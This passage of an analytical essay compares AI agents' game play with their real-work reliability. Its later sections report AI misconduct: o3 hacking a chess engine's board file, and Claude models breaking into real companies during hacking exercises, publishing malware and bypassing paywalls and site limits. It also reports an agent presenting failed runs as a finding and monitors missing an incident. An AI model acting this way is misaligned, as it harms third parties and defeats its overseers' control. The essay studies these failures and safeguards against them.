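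The counter has to measure the right thing. Badges measure progress in Pokémon well, but they may be days apart. The number of squares explored changes more often, but an agent can raise it by wandering. A count of potatoes would have made Astra appear to be doing well. Counters probably work best in pairs, with one for the final goal and one for the current subgoal, so that an agent can see when only the subgoal count is rising.

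Another option is to restart. The mildest restart clears the context window, so the agent looks at the same situation again with only its notes. This might have helped Opus 4.5 outside the gym, but it doesn't correct a false note, because the agent reads the note again as soon as it starts. Restarting the whole game undoes the agent's earlier mistakes but also erases its progress. The stream's game was restarted when Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, and the new model took about 30,000 steps to get back to Victory Road.

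A person can also give a hint. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* reports a guess by the writer's friend, who had watched much of the stream, that guidance from a person about once an hour would have got Claude 3.7 Sonnet ten times further. Nobody tested this, but the table of delays makes it believable. A hint such as "Pick up the thing on the floor" might have saved Opus 4.5 most of its 50,000 steps in Silph Co.

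People need such hints too. One reader of the post recalled getting stuck in the first room of Pokémon Red at eight or nine years old, because the player has to stand on a rug and press down to leave. Other players had the same problem, and the rug sticks out further in the remake. A child can ask a parent or look up the answer, but an agent may not have anyone to ask, and even if it does, it first has to recognise that it needs help.

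### Returning to the last subgoal

*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes restarting automatic, though that is not its main purpose. A language model studies records of an old Atari game and writes a program that predicts what each action will do, and a second model uses those predictions to choose its moves. The software around the second model also contains a precise rule for getting it unstuck.

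In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game, the character has to reach a ladder, climb down it, cross a rope, fetch a key and take it to a door. The researchers divided this into eight subgoals that had to come in order, and wrote a small program to test for each. The character has reached the foot of the ladder, for example, when its lower edge is within eight pixels of the ladder's base. The rule then works like this:

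1. The software saves the state of the game at the start.
2. The model sees the current state, the number of subgoals completed and the predicted result of each action, and chooses what to do.
3. The game carries out the choice, and the software tests whether the character has reached the next subgoal.
4. If it has, the software adds one to the count and saves the game again.
5. If the character dies, or 12 steps pass without a new subgoal, the software restores the latest save and the model tries again from there.

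The software runs its tests on the real game, never on a prediction or the model's own account. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not have made its mistake about Mt. Moon under this rule, because the count would not have gone up.

We don't know how much the rule helps, because Dong and colleagues never ran their planning tests without it. It wasn't enough for some models. With Mind-Studio's predictions, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed all eight subgoals, Claude 4 Sonnet completed five and DeepSeek-V4-Flash two. When the researchers replaced the predictions with the game's actual outcomes, Claude 4 Sonnet also completed all eight. Qwen3-Coder-480B stopped at five, even though it too had the actual outcomes and could go back after every failure. Each of these results comes from one run.

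One possible reason is that the model learns nothing from being sent back. The three inputs that Dong and colleagues list for it don't include a record of the attempt that just failed. They also ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same reply to the same prompt. A model in a restored game may therefore get the same prompt as before and make the same choice. In a run of 300 steps, it could repeat this loop more than 20 times. A one-line note listing the moves that had already failed would be easy to add and test.

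The rule uses a limit of 12 steps to decide whether an agent is stuck or just slow. This can work in a short game where the researchers know roughly how far apart the subgoals are. In Pokémon, a limit of 12 would undo almost everything the agent did, while a limit of 50,000 would let it waste weeks. To choose a good limit, someone has to know how long the next part of the task should take.

If the character reaches a subgoal in a position where it can't avoid dying, the software still saves that position and keeps returning to it. The agent would then need to go back two subgoals instead of one, which this rule doesn't allow.

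### Mistakes that can't be undone

Neither Claude on the stream nor Astra in Minecraft could return to an earlier point by restoring a saved game, so each had to deal with the consequences of its actions. Pokémon makes this fairly easy, because a player who loses a battle wakes up at a Pokémon Centre, and the game doesn't let players throw away items they need to finish the story.

Opus 4.5 benefited from this in the Safari Zone, a park where the player has to find a set of gold teeth to trade for Strength, the move that pushes boulders. It walked past the teeth on its first visit, although it had mentioned Strength earlier, and only discovered much later that it couldn't continue without the move. The teeth were still there, and it used its notes to find the way back, so fixing the mistake took only a short trip.

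Astra's loss was harder to repair. The six blaze rods were gone for good, but the world contained more blazes, so Astra could have replaced the rods with some hours of work. Death in NetHack can't be repaired at all, and neither can some bad pushes in Sokoban.

Some losses are permanent only because of how people built the harness. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet deleted its notes on Mt. Moon, it had to explore the cave again. If the harness had kept old versions of its files, the model could have restored the notes in one step. Text takes up very little space, so there is hardly ever a good reason to let an agent erase the only copy of its notes.

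Persistence works well where mistakes are reversible, because an agent with a tiny chance of success on each step will usually succeed eventually. If Opus 4.5 had one chance in 50,000 of picking up the card key on each step, it had a 63% chance of doing so within 50,000 steps. If each step also carried one chance in 10,000 of a mistake that ended the run, that mistake would be five times as likely as finding the key, and the agent would find the key first only about one time in six.

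The habit of trying everything can therefore help an agent in Pokémon but seriously hurt it in NetHack. An agent that is stuck in a game like NetHack should start with actions it can undo, such as looking around, reading its notes or walking to another room. It should try untested potions or fight strange monsters only after those actions have failed. It has to know which actions are reversible before it takes them. Opus 4.6 deleted its description of the floor switch as routine tidying, and nothing in the game showed that it had lost anything.

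## Whether success in games carries over to real work

GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on its third attempt. A company considering Astra for a job would want to know how likely it is to win again, and whether an agent that can win NetHack can also do paid work. Three games provide little evidence on the first question, but there is better evidence on the second because several groups have now given whole jobs to the same models that play the games.

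### What one win in three attempts proves

Astra's one win in three games is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true win rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. If the true rate were 0.8%, Astra would have a 2.5% chance of winning at least one of three games. If it were 91%, Astra would have about a 2.5% chance of winning no more than one.

This calculation assumes that somebody decided in advance to play three games. If the plan was to keep playing until Astra won, the upper limit falls to 84%, because a stronger player would rarely lose twice before winning. The lower limit stays the same.

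The Minecraft team's single win in a single published run rules out only success rates below 2.5%.

It takes many attempts to show that an agent is dependable. An agent with a 90% success rate has a 4.7% chance of succeeding 29 times in a row, so it takes 29 straight successes to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 90%. Showing that the rate is above 99% takes 299 straight successes. If the agent fails even once in either series, it needs more attempts to reach the same confidence.

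### At least once, or every time

If an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability p, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which researchers call pass@k. Its chance of succeeding in all k attempts is p^k, which they call pass^k. The two measures differ widely for the same agent, as these figures for ten attempts show.

| Success rate | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
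|---|---|---|
| 17% | 84% | About 1 in 50 million |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Almost certain | 35% |
| 98% | Almost certain | 82% |

The first and last rows are GPT-6 Astra's win rates in Slay the Spire at the hardest and base difficulties, respectively. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report them in *The Epoch Brief* from SpireClimb, a benchmark in which a model plays this card game by clicking on the screen. Astra's win rate falls quickly as the game gets harder. Top human players win an estimated 85% of runs at the hardest difficulty.

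The measure that matters depends on the job. Someone who asks for ten logos and picks one needs only one good result, but an agent that pays ten suppliers must get every payment right.

Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. An agent might instead always succeed at nine kinds of task and always fail at the tenth. Its average success rate is also 90%, but retrying the tenth task never helps. Telling the two kinds of agent apart requires repeated attempts at the same task, and most tests of real work allow only one.

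### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an agent can do a whole freelance job. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built it from 240 projects that professionals had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

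The best agent in October 2025 passed 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This improvement is far too large to be luck. If the model was tested on all 240 projects, it passed 99, and the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 48%.

GPT-6 Astra won NetHack and finished Portal, but Anthropic's table gives it about 21% on freelance projects, meaning that about four in five fell short of the professional's work. Success at famous games evidently doesn't mean a model can do most jobs a client would pay for.

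The failures of the 2025 agents suggest one reason success in games may not carry over to real work. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in about 46% of the failed projects and incomplete work in about 36%. Games rarely penalize poor quality. The Gemini team killed the dragon after 605 deaths and a lot of clumsy play, and the kill still counted in full, whereas a client who gets a clumsy floor plan will ask for another one.

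### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents on work that the company's researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

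The longer tasks went better than a simple model of accumulating errors would predict. If the risk of failing is the same in each hour's worth of work, and the longer tasks are twice as long on average, an agent that completes 46% of the shorter tasks should complete 0.46², or 21%, of the longer ones. OpenAI reports 35%. For March, the same calculation predicts 5%, but the actual figure was 13%.

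One likely explanation is that the kind of task matters more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. If some kinds of task suit agents and others don't, agents will often succeed at the suitable ones even when they are long.

The 25% figure fits poorly with Togelius's view of coding as a well-behaved game. Code for serving models has to work with a large existing system, and a change that passes its own test can slow down or break something elsewhere.

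OpenAI produced these estimates about its own products, and the times are also estimates, since nobody timed a person doing each task. The mix of tasks may also have changed. Researchers who saw agents succeed in March probably gave them harder work by October, in which case the figures understate the agents' improvement. Or the researchers may have learned which tasks to do themselves, in which case some of the improvement came from their choice of tasks.

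An agent can still save time on a task that needs human help. If it does three hours of work correctly and a researcher fixes one setting, the researcher has saved most of an afternoon. But the researcher had to be there to notice the setting, so the whole task wasn't delegated. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that humans remain central to AI development. The article adds that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

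Running a research programme involves choosing research tasks as well as completing them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early results on an evaluation called InnovationEval that AI can't yet automate AI R&D.

### A research group tries to automate itself

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

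Epoch graded the results by the criteria it would use to judge an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

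Even with a much higher average, most work would still need correction. If a report has 20 requirements and the agent meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 36% of its reports will meet all 20.

Tests of newer models led to the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. However, two Claude models met the contractor standard when analysing a data centre.

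This result sounds worse for the models than it is. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do will always leave a test made up of the ones they fail. Most new employees would also have trouble meeting the full standard in one attempt without asking questions.

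Epoch's strict standard also helps explain why Fable 5.2 passed 41.3% of freelance projects but none of Epoch's tasks. A freelance project passes if evaluators think it is at least as good as one professional's work, which may itself have faults, while Epoch requires the agent to get everything right.

The mistakes are more informative than the scores. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about what the models could do. In NetHack, a mistake like this would soon have shown up in the character's health, but the experiment ran to the end and produced numbers without giving an error.

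### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures an agent's ability as a length of time. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the human time increases. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the success rate on the curve is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it is 80%.

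The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success declines.

In November 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These figures imply that b is about 0.58, and extending the same curve gives a 95% horizon of roughly two minutes. That extrapolation is crude, partly because a few faulty tasks could hold down the success rate on short jobs. Still, it is misleading to say that such a model can do five-hour tasks, because it could do only about half of them and the person delegating would not know in advance which ones.

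By February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take human experts 14.5 hours about half the time, with a confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. Models from late 2026 are stronger, so the tasks they can complete half the time are presumably longer, and that length is presumably even harder to measure with the same set of tasks.

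The horizon refers to the time a person needs for a task, not the time the agent spends on it. The time a person needs to finish a game is a poor guide to how well an agent will do at other work. The Gemini agents finished the main story of Minecraft, which typically takes a player 45 hours, but in the same season OpenAI's agents finished only about a third of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours. Much of a long game consists of walking, mining and fighting the same monsters, which a player can repeat for hours once they have learned how, while five hours of research may involve very little repetition.

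### Do game scores predict other scores?

If games measured a general ability to get things done, the models that play best should also do best on other tests. Karten and colleagues checked this for Pokémon battles, using 16 models that appear in both their competition and BenchPress, a table of results on 49 standard benchmarks. They compared the models' benchmark rankings with their rankings by battle score, which is a model's expected chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent.

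They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings and n is the number of models, then, without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The average size of the correlation across the 49 benchmarks was 0.45, and the highest was 0.77. With 16 models, a correlation of 0.45 means that a model's positions in the two rankings typically differ by about five places, and 0.77 means about three. If the rankings were unrelated, the typical difference would be six or seven places.

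A correlation of 0.45 suggests that battling is moderately related to the standard tests, since with 16 models, unrelated scores would give an average correlation of about 0.2 by luck alone. Karten and colleagues therefore go too far in calling battling "nearly orthogonal" to the tests, meaning nearly unrelated. The highest of the 49 correlations deserves less weight, because the largest of so many usually overstates the relationship.

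Their other result supports their argument better. The standard benchmark scores in BenchPress largely repeat one another, with two underlying factors accounting for 91% of the variation between models. The same two factors account for only 27% of the variation in battle scores. Some models near the top of the standard tests did very badly in battles, and some did the reverse. Weaker models also tended to follow a small tactical error with worse ones and lose games they could still have won. A test made of separate questions can't reveal this, because a wrong answer to one question doesn't make the next any harder.

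None of this shows directly whether games predict performance at work. The standard benchmarks are mostly questions, coding problems and similar tasks, so a game could predict performance on a long job well even if it predicts benchmark scores poorly. The comparison also leaves out the exploring and note-keeping that make a full Pokémon game interesting, because a battle lasts only about 20 to 100 turns.

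Comparing models across several generations is also a problem, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Their scores on any two tests will tend to rise together even if the skills are unrelated. It would be more convincing to train a model on games alone and test whether its freelance work improved.

Comparing successive models gives a rough check on whether gains in games carry over. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in the same harness. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer tasks, OpenAI reports that the score rose from 65.7% to 72.6% and the time per task fell from roughly 75 minutes to 40. The scales aren't comparable, but someone who saw only the game scores would have expected a much bigger change in office work.

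Mantell and Stewart suggest that a model that does well at Slay the Spire may be better prepared for computer work, since both require clicking the right things for a long time without help. It is plausible that the clicking skill carries over, but that doesn't explain why a model that almost never loses at the game's base difficulty failed every task at Epoch.

### Length and hidden information

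Of the skills that games require, the ability to keep working for a long time probably carries over best. Long games and large software projects both require an agent to keep notes, continue after its context is compacted, and pick up unfinished plans. OpenAI's programming agent uses the same memory features that raised Astra's scores in games. The success rate on four-to-eight-hour research tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so length alone is becoming less of an obstacle.

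An agent that can keep track of one long task can't necessarily keep track of another. In 2025, general-purpose coding agents lost track of their progress in Pokémon Emerald, even though the same models succeeded in the game with a different harness. There is no reason to assume that skill at Pokémon carries over to coding without a suitable harness either.

Skill at handling hidden information in games carries over in part to real work. An agent searching a dungeon for a staircase and one searching a company's files for last year's budget both have to decide where to look, remember where they have looked and revise their guesses.

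At work, though, the most important hidden information is often what somebody wants. Although Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style when asking for a new graphic, the model produced a chart so crowded with information that it was hard to read. A designer at Epoch made a simple one.

This seems surprising given that Astra inferred the rules of new games in ARC-AGI-3 from a few moves. The reason may be that those games show the effect of every move, while nothing on the screen indicates that a chart has become too cluttered. An agent that can't judge how much a reader can take in has to ask someone, which Epoch's test didn't allow.

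### Clear endings, retries and automatic scoring

Games have a clear end, but in most jobs the worker has to decide when the result is good enough, and Hong found that models are bad at this. In research tasks, they relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they have little reason to keep improving a mediocre draft.

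Games also let a player try again with little penalty, as the Gemini agents did after every death. Work allows some retries too. For example, an agent can write five drafts before it sends one, but the extra drafts help only if the agent can tell which is best.

Suppose an agent succeeds at a research task 46% of the time and makes three independent attempts. If a reliable check can identify a successful attempt, the success rate rises to 1 − 0.54³, or 84%. If the agent has to choose among the three at random, the rate stays at 46%. Games check every attempt automatically. Without such a check, most of the benefit of retrying disappears, so a model's record in games that allow retries without penalty is likely to exaggerate how well it will do in a job where someone has to judge the result.

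Without an automatic check, a person has to check the agent's work, which may take more time than delegating saves. Suppose a job takes a person t hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and checking takes c hours. If the person redoes every failed job from scratch, delegating takes them c + (1 − p)t hours on average, so it saves time only if c is less than pt.

At a 46% success rate, delegating a three-hour job saves time only if checking the result takes less than about 1 hour 23 minutes. The limit rises to 2 hours 22 minutes at the 79% that OpenAI's agents achieved in monitoring training runs, and falls to 45 minutes at the 25% they achieved in writing serving code. Reviewing unfamiliar code for a large system can easily take longer than 45 minutes. It takes a few seconds to see whether a basic chart is acceptable, which may be why making such charts was the first of these tasks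 that Epoch partly handed over.

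## When an agent pursues the goal by means nobody approved

Someone who gives an agent only a goal wants it to find methods they haven't thought of. Nobody told the Gemini agents in Minecraft to trap Endermen under low ceilings or to climb pillars on stacks of dirt, and both ideas were welcome. But the same freedom lets an agent reach a goal in a way its user would have refused. That still counts as a success in most scores, although the agent wasn't reliable in any useful sense.

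### A boat race and a chess game

In the classic case, from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program by trial and error to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

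Unlike that program, a language model has a concept of a race, so it is less likely to confuse points with winning, but it may still win in a way that defeats the purpose of the game. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's software in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack it in 36% of 123 runs.

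o3 did not win a single game fairly. Someone who looked only at its wins would take it for a very strong player, but its reliability at chess was zero. The experiment was harsh, since the only honest outcome available to the model was to lose. This also happens at work, where a person may ask for something that nobody can do within the rules.

### Attacks on real systems

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard test of hacking skill, a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic gave its Claude models exercises of this kind that set a goal but prescribed no method. In July 2026 the company disclosed that models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during these exercises. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth incident.

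The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of the prompts listed the systems the models could attack. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of work, with no human messages.

Anthropic examined three of the incidents in depth and found that the models had gone wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had the same name. It almost never questioned this assumption.

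An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could see was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. The model stopped its attack when it discovered that the internet was real. However, when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the record, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but when Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the history of the run, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic then edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model wrote more often that it might do harm, but its actions barely changed, and it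 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic identifies two faults in these runs. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task. Claude Fable 5 showed biased reasoning in a business test, where it talked itself into fixing prices after calling the practice unethical.

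In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' account of their beliefs. Anyone who reviews an agent's work by reading its explanations could make the same mistake.

In the September incidents, the models pursued only the exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. By contrast, in some of the case studies Anthropic published in July, a model acted on a motive of its own, such as protecting another model. The September incidents are more relevant to delegation because the models were trying to do what someone had asked.

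### Smaller cases, closer to ordinary work

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. In most cases it met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

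Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world effects and considers them much less severe than the break-ins. Some of the cases involved websites run by US government agencies, and the company notified each agency. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

These cases matter more than the break-ins for most people who delegate work, because few users ask an agent to attack a network. Many ask it to collect data from websites or fill in forms, and websites have many restrictions.

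### When persistence is a fault

Persistence got Claude Opus 4.5 through parts of Pokémon Red, where the designers put locked doors for players to get past. The owner of a website uses a payment page to keep out anyone who hasn't paid, but to an agent the page looks much like a locked door in the game, since both block what it tries. An agent that has learned to try another way whenever one fails will treat them the same unless it also considers who set the obstacle and why.

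Games also nearly always have a solution, so a stuck player can assume that some permitted action will work. A worker can't assume this, and sometimes the right result is a message explaining that the job isn't possible within the limits.

Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had conflicting clues about whether it was real and no solution within its scope. It has since built a simulated exercise whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took such actions in about 30% of runs, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Since they were right, it is hard to know how they would behave on a real network.

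If an agent keeps trying new ideas without checking them against its limits, it becomes more likely to break a limit the longer it is stuck. If one idea in 50 is forbidden, the chance that the agent has tried at least one forbidden idea is 18% after ten ideas and 87% after a hundred. The real risk probably rises faster, because the agent will use up the obvious permitted ideas first.

A user needs an agent that keeps trying permitted methods and stops when it runs out of them. Making agents give up sooner would be a poor solution, because the Minecraft agents' programs often failed, and stopping at the first error would have achieved nothing.

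There is some evidence that a model can do both. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The clues gave it a reason to stop without making it any worse at hacking. Training may help too. Anthropic found that adding more training exercises aimed at good behaviour reduced biased reasoning. It also found that the rate of biased reasoning did not rise during ordinary training on tasks. That makes it less likely that rewarding models for finishing tasks caused the biased reasoning, though it doesn't settle where the recklessness came from.

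### How often agents break limits

Published rates of unapproved actions differ enormously. Anthropic's July review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested it. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 10% to 36%.

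These figures are compatible. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, while in most of the 141,006 runs the model may never have had a reason to leave the exercise. The term "unsanctioned actions" also covers more than break-ins. A rate averaged over every run mostly reflects how rarely agents meet a limit, but someone who delegates work also needs to know what an agent does when it meets one.

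Low rates can also be misleading in long tasks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in under 0.01% of completions. The Minecraft run took about 24,000 calls to the model, so if a completion is a single reply, a rate just under 0.01% could mean two circumventions in a run of that length.

Tests may also exaggerate the problem. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in real use when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six made the safe choice less often in the tests.

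Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that the task was a test made no significant difference. Telling a model the test's true purpose or a false one changed its results substantially, in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps most often stated a wrong purpose. If a model treats a test as a measure of hacking skill, for example, it may ignore a warning that it would follow when working for a customer.

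This makes the 80% and 30% figures poor predictors of behavior in ordinary use. It is less reassuring about the incidents, because real companies were harmed even though the models wrote, and may have believed, that they were in an exercise.

A useful test would report, for each run, whether the agent finished and whether it respected the limits. Suppose one agent completes 90 of 100 tasks but breaks a limit in 15 of those, while another completes 80 and breaks a limit in two. The first has the higher completion rate, but the second is more reliable because it completes 78 tasks within the limits, compared with 75 for the first. The Remote Labor Index doesn't measure this difference, because its evaluators judge only the finished work, not how the agent produced it.

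### How OpenAI wants models to read instructions

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new text that warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful when its users have failed to foresee something. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. Under the Spec, the model should consider how the user might react to facts they have overlooked, raise those facts when appropriate, and leave the decision to the user.

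Suppose someone asks an agent for sales figures that turn out to be behind a $40 paywall. An agent that considers only the literal request might get around the paywall. One that guesses might assume the user would gladly pay, and buy access. Under the Spec, the agent should mention the price and ask whether to pay, or offer a free source if there is one. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) had already told models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask questions where appropriate.

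Two additions apply directly to the incidents. Models should not get around a prohibition indirectly or by handing the forbidden part to another agent. They should also treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or somebody has described it as one.

The rule about side effects is a good response to biased reasoning. Mythos 5 could excuse almost anything by arguing that its surroundings were simulated. Under this rule that argument makes no difference, so the model gains nothing by making it. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects must be real too. This may be because a hacking exercise requires the model to treat an attack on its target as permitted, while harm to anyone else would be a side effect.

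Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI moved its broader principle about controlling side effects to a level that users can override. He complains that many of the new examples are too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The paywall case is easy, but it is harder to say whether an agent may open a second free account to keep working after the first reaches its daily limit.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the company says its current models don't yet fully reflect it, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

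### Limits, approvals and checkpoints

A user can restrict an agent without approving every action. The easiest way is to state the limits along with the goal, as Google's researchers did when they told the Minecraft agents to stay within the rules of normal play. This takes a few sentences, but the user has to foresee what could go wrong, and limits that are too strict rule out good ideas. How well this works also depends on the model. Clues about authorisation made a large difference to Opus 4.7's behaviour, while Mythos 5 often went outside the stated scope in Anthropic's simulated exercise.

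Approving every action takes far more time. If a person had spent 30 seconds checking each of the 2,783 programs in the Minecraft run, the checks would have taken 23 hours, compared with 27 hours for the whole run. People who approve thousands of harmless actions are also likely to stop reading them.

It makes more sense to ask for approval only when a mistake would be costly. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, H the cost of the harm, d the share of harmful actions that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review. A review is worth having if

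pdH > c.

Suppose a review costs $2 and catches 90% of harmful actions. If a mistake would cost $10,000, the review is worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeds one in 4,500. If the agent can undo the mistake for $20, the chance has to exceed 11%. This is why people often reserve approvals for payments, deletions, publications and messages to outsiders. In one run described earlier, only two of 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, so a person could have checked both in a minute and might have noticed that one message was going to the wrong recipient.

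The agent shouldn't decide which actions need approval, because a model that wrongly concludes that its surroundings are simulated can also wrongly conclude that an upload is harmless. Ordinary software can sort most actions by type. For example, it can identify a payment regardless of what the model concludes about it.

Checkpoints, where the agent pauses at set times for a person to review its work, take less attention but catch mistakes later. With a checkpoint every four hours, a harmful action goes unnoticed for two hours on average. That delay is acceptable for a draft report, but too long for software that strangers have already installed. The reviewer also needs to see what the agent did, not only its summary. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated.

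Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automatic check that blocks an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's later tests, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A different check, which the company already uses in Claude Code, would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

False alarms limit how strict such a check can be. If each one ends the task, the check must wrongly block fewer than about one in 26,000 harmless actions for an agent to have a 90% chance of taking 2,783 actions without a false alarm. The check can be wrong much more often if it only pauses the agent and asks a person, but then somebody has to be available to answer.

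Asking when something is unclear has the same drawback. An agent that asks at midnight may wait until morning, although it can often work on another part of the job in the meantime. The harness also has to let the agent ask, or at least stop. In the fourth incident in Anthropic's September report, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its exercise, found that it couldn't, and then broke into other organisations' systems. Adding a button for ending the task and reporting why would have taken very little work.
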